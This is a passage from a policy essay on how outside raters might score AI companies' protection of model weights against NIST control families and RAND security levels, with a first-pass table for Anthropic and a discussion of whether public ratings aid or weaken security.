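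Raters can also find some evidence outside company documents. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. For a company of 5,000, that means 250 people. A rater could estimate the team's actual size from job advertisements and professional profiles. A large team can still do poor work, so the estimate is more useful for identifying a clearly understaffed team than for confirming good security.

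### A first pass over Anthropic

The table applies the method to Anthropic, using only the section headings of its risk reports and the measures highlighted in its public statements. In one of those statements, from May 2025, the company announced stronger safeguards for its most capable model, said it had more than 100 security controls, and described a few of them.

| Family | Best evidence in a first pass | Mark |
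|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC) | Two people must authorize access to weights | Asserted |
| Audit and accountability (AU) | Monitoring of internal use | Asserted |
| Assessment (CA) | Outside evaluators with "employee-like access" | Asserted |
| Configuration management (CM) | Review of code changes and an allowlist for software | Asserted |
| Incident response (IR) | A section on responding to incidents that monitoring finds | Asserted |
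| Risk assessment (RA) | Published risk reports | Public |
| Communications protection (SC) | Early limits on outgoing bandwidth | Asserted |
| System integrity (SI) | A section on security monitoring | Asserted |
| AT, CP, IA, MA, MP, PE, PL, PS, SA and SR | None | Absent |

One family is rated public, seven are asserted and ten are blank. The blank families contain 166 of the high baseline's 370 entries, or 45 percent. They include physical protection, staff screening, media handling and suppliers, and a thief could exploit gaps in any of these areas. The asserted families contain another 193 entries, but the evidence for each family is a statement or a heading that may cover only one or two of its entries. The public family contains the remaining 11, and the risk reports don't show that the company meets all of them.

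Reading the reports in full would fill some of these gaps, but probably not many. In the earlier report, the list of notable controls starts on page 101 and the next section starts on page 102. Even if the list had 30 controls and each matched a different entry in the baseline, they would cover only 8 percent of it. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest grade for information sharing, a B+, so the same table would probably be emptier for most other developers.

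A rater who checked only the 370 entries would give Anthropic no credit for two of the most useful items in the table, two-person authorization (AC-3(2)) and limits on outgoing bandwidth (SC-7(10)).

The evaluators are harder to score. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as having employee-like access to Anthropic's models. Such access could let them check claims about weight security, but it doesn't necessarily include the key server or the approval system. The rater should ask whether any of the three has tested those systems, and leave the mark at "asserted" until someone publishes an answer.

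### Is a shared yardstick worth having?

The main argument for rating AI companies is that a theft could harm people who have no say in how a company protects its weights. RAND similarly argues that if security is left entirely to internal teams, one team's idiosyncratic view could have effects far beyond its company. Policymakers need to know how a company's measures translate into security. Numbered controls help because they let an outsider ask every developer the same specific question. For example, asking which actions a developer has listed under AC-3(2) requires a more specific answer than asking whether it limits access, to which any developer could say yes.

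Publishing comparisons may also lead companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers respond when their reputation is at stake, and that one company's commitment is evidence against another's claim that the same step is impractical. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing. The results would be easier to compare if every company reported against the same list.

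Critics can reply that companies will work toward the score. Suppose company A meets all 370 entries and adds nothing. Company B drops 20 entries that only keep services running, records its reasons, and adds the 22 entries from the SL5 draft that the baseline lacks. A simple count of baseline entries gives A 100 percent and B 95 percent, although B's weights are very likely harder to steal. Such a count would reward paperwork and penalize tailoring that NIST allows. This is a strong argument against a single percentage, but a weaker one against publishing a mark for each family, since readers could see what B had dropped and added.

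Disclosure can also weaken security. At SL4, RAND wants developers to treat sensitive details of their weight security as confidential and to avoid discussing the system outside secure locations. A company that improved from SL3 to SL4 might therefore publish less, and an outside rater would have to leave more of its entries blank even though its security had improved. A criminal group could also use a table comparing several companies to choose which one to attack first. The most capable states probably learn much of this by other means, so publication would help weaker attackers more.

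As a sensible compromise, Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving security vulnerabilities out of public documents but making them available to auditors or other suitable parties. For weights, an assessor could publish the date of the test and the finding that removing a useful part of the model over the network would take more than two years. The rate of the cap, the maker of the device and the layout of the network could stay confidential. If the assessor found a serious gap, the assessor could delay publication for a fixed period while the company repaired it.

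Such a scheme depends on who controls publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. But if a company did veto a review, the public would never see it. A contract for rating weight security should let the company redact the details of a weakness but not the rating.
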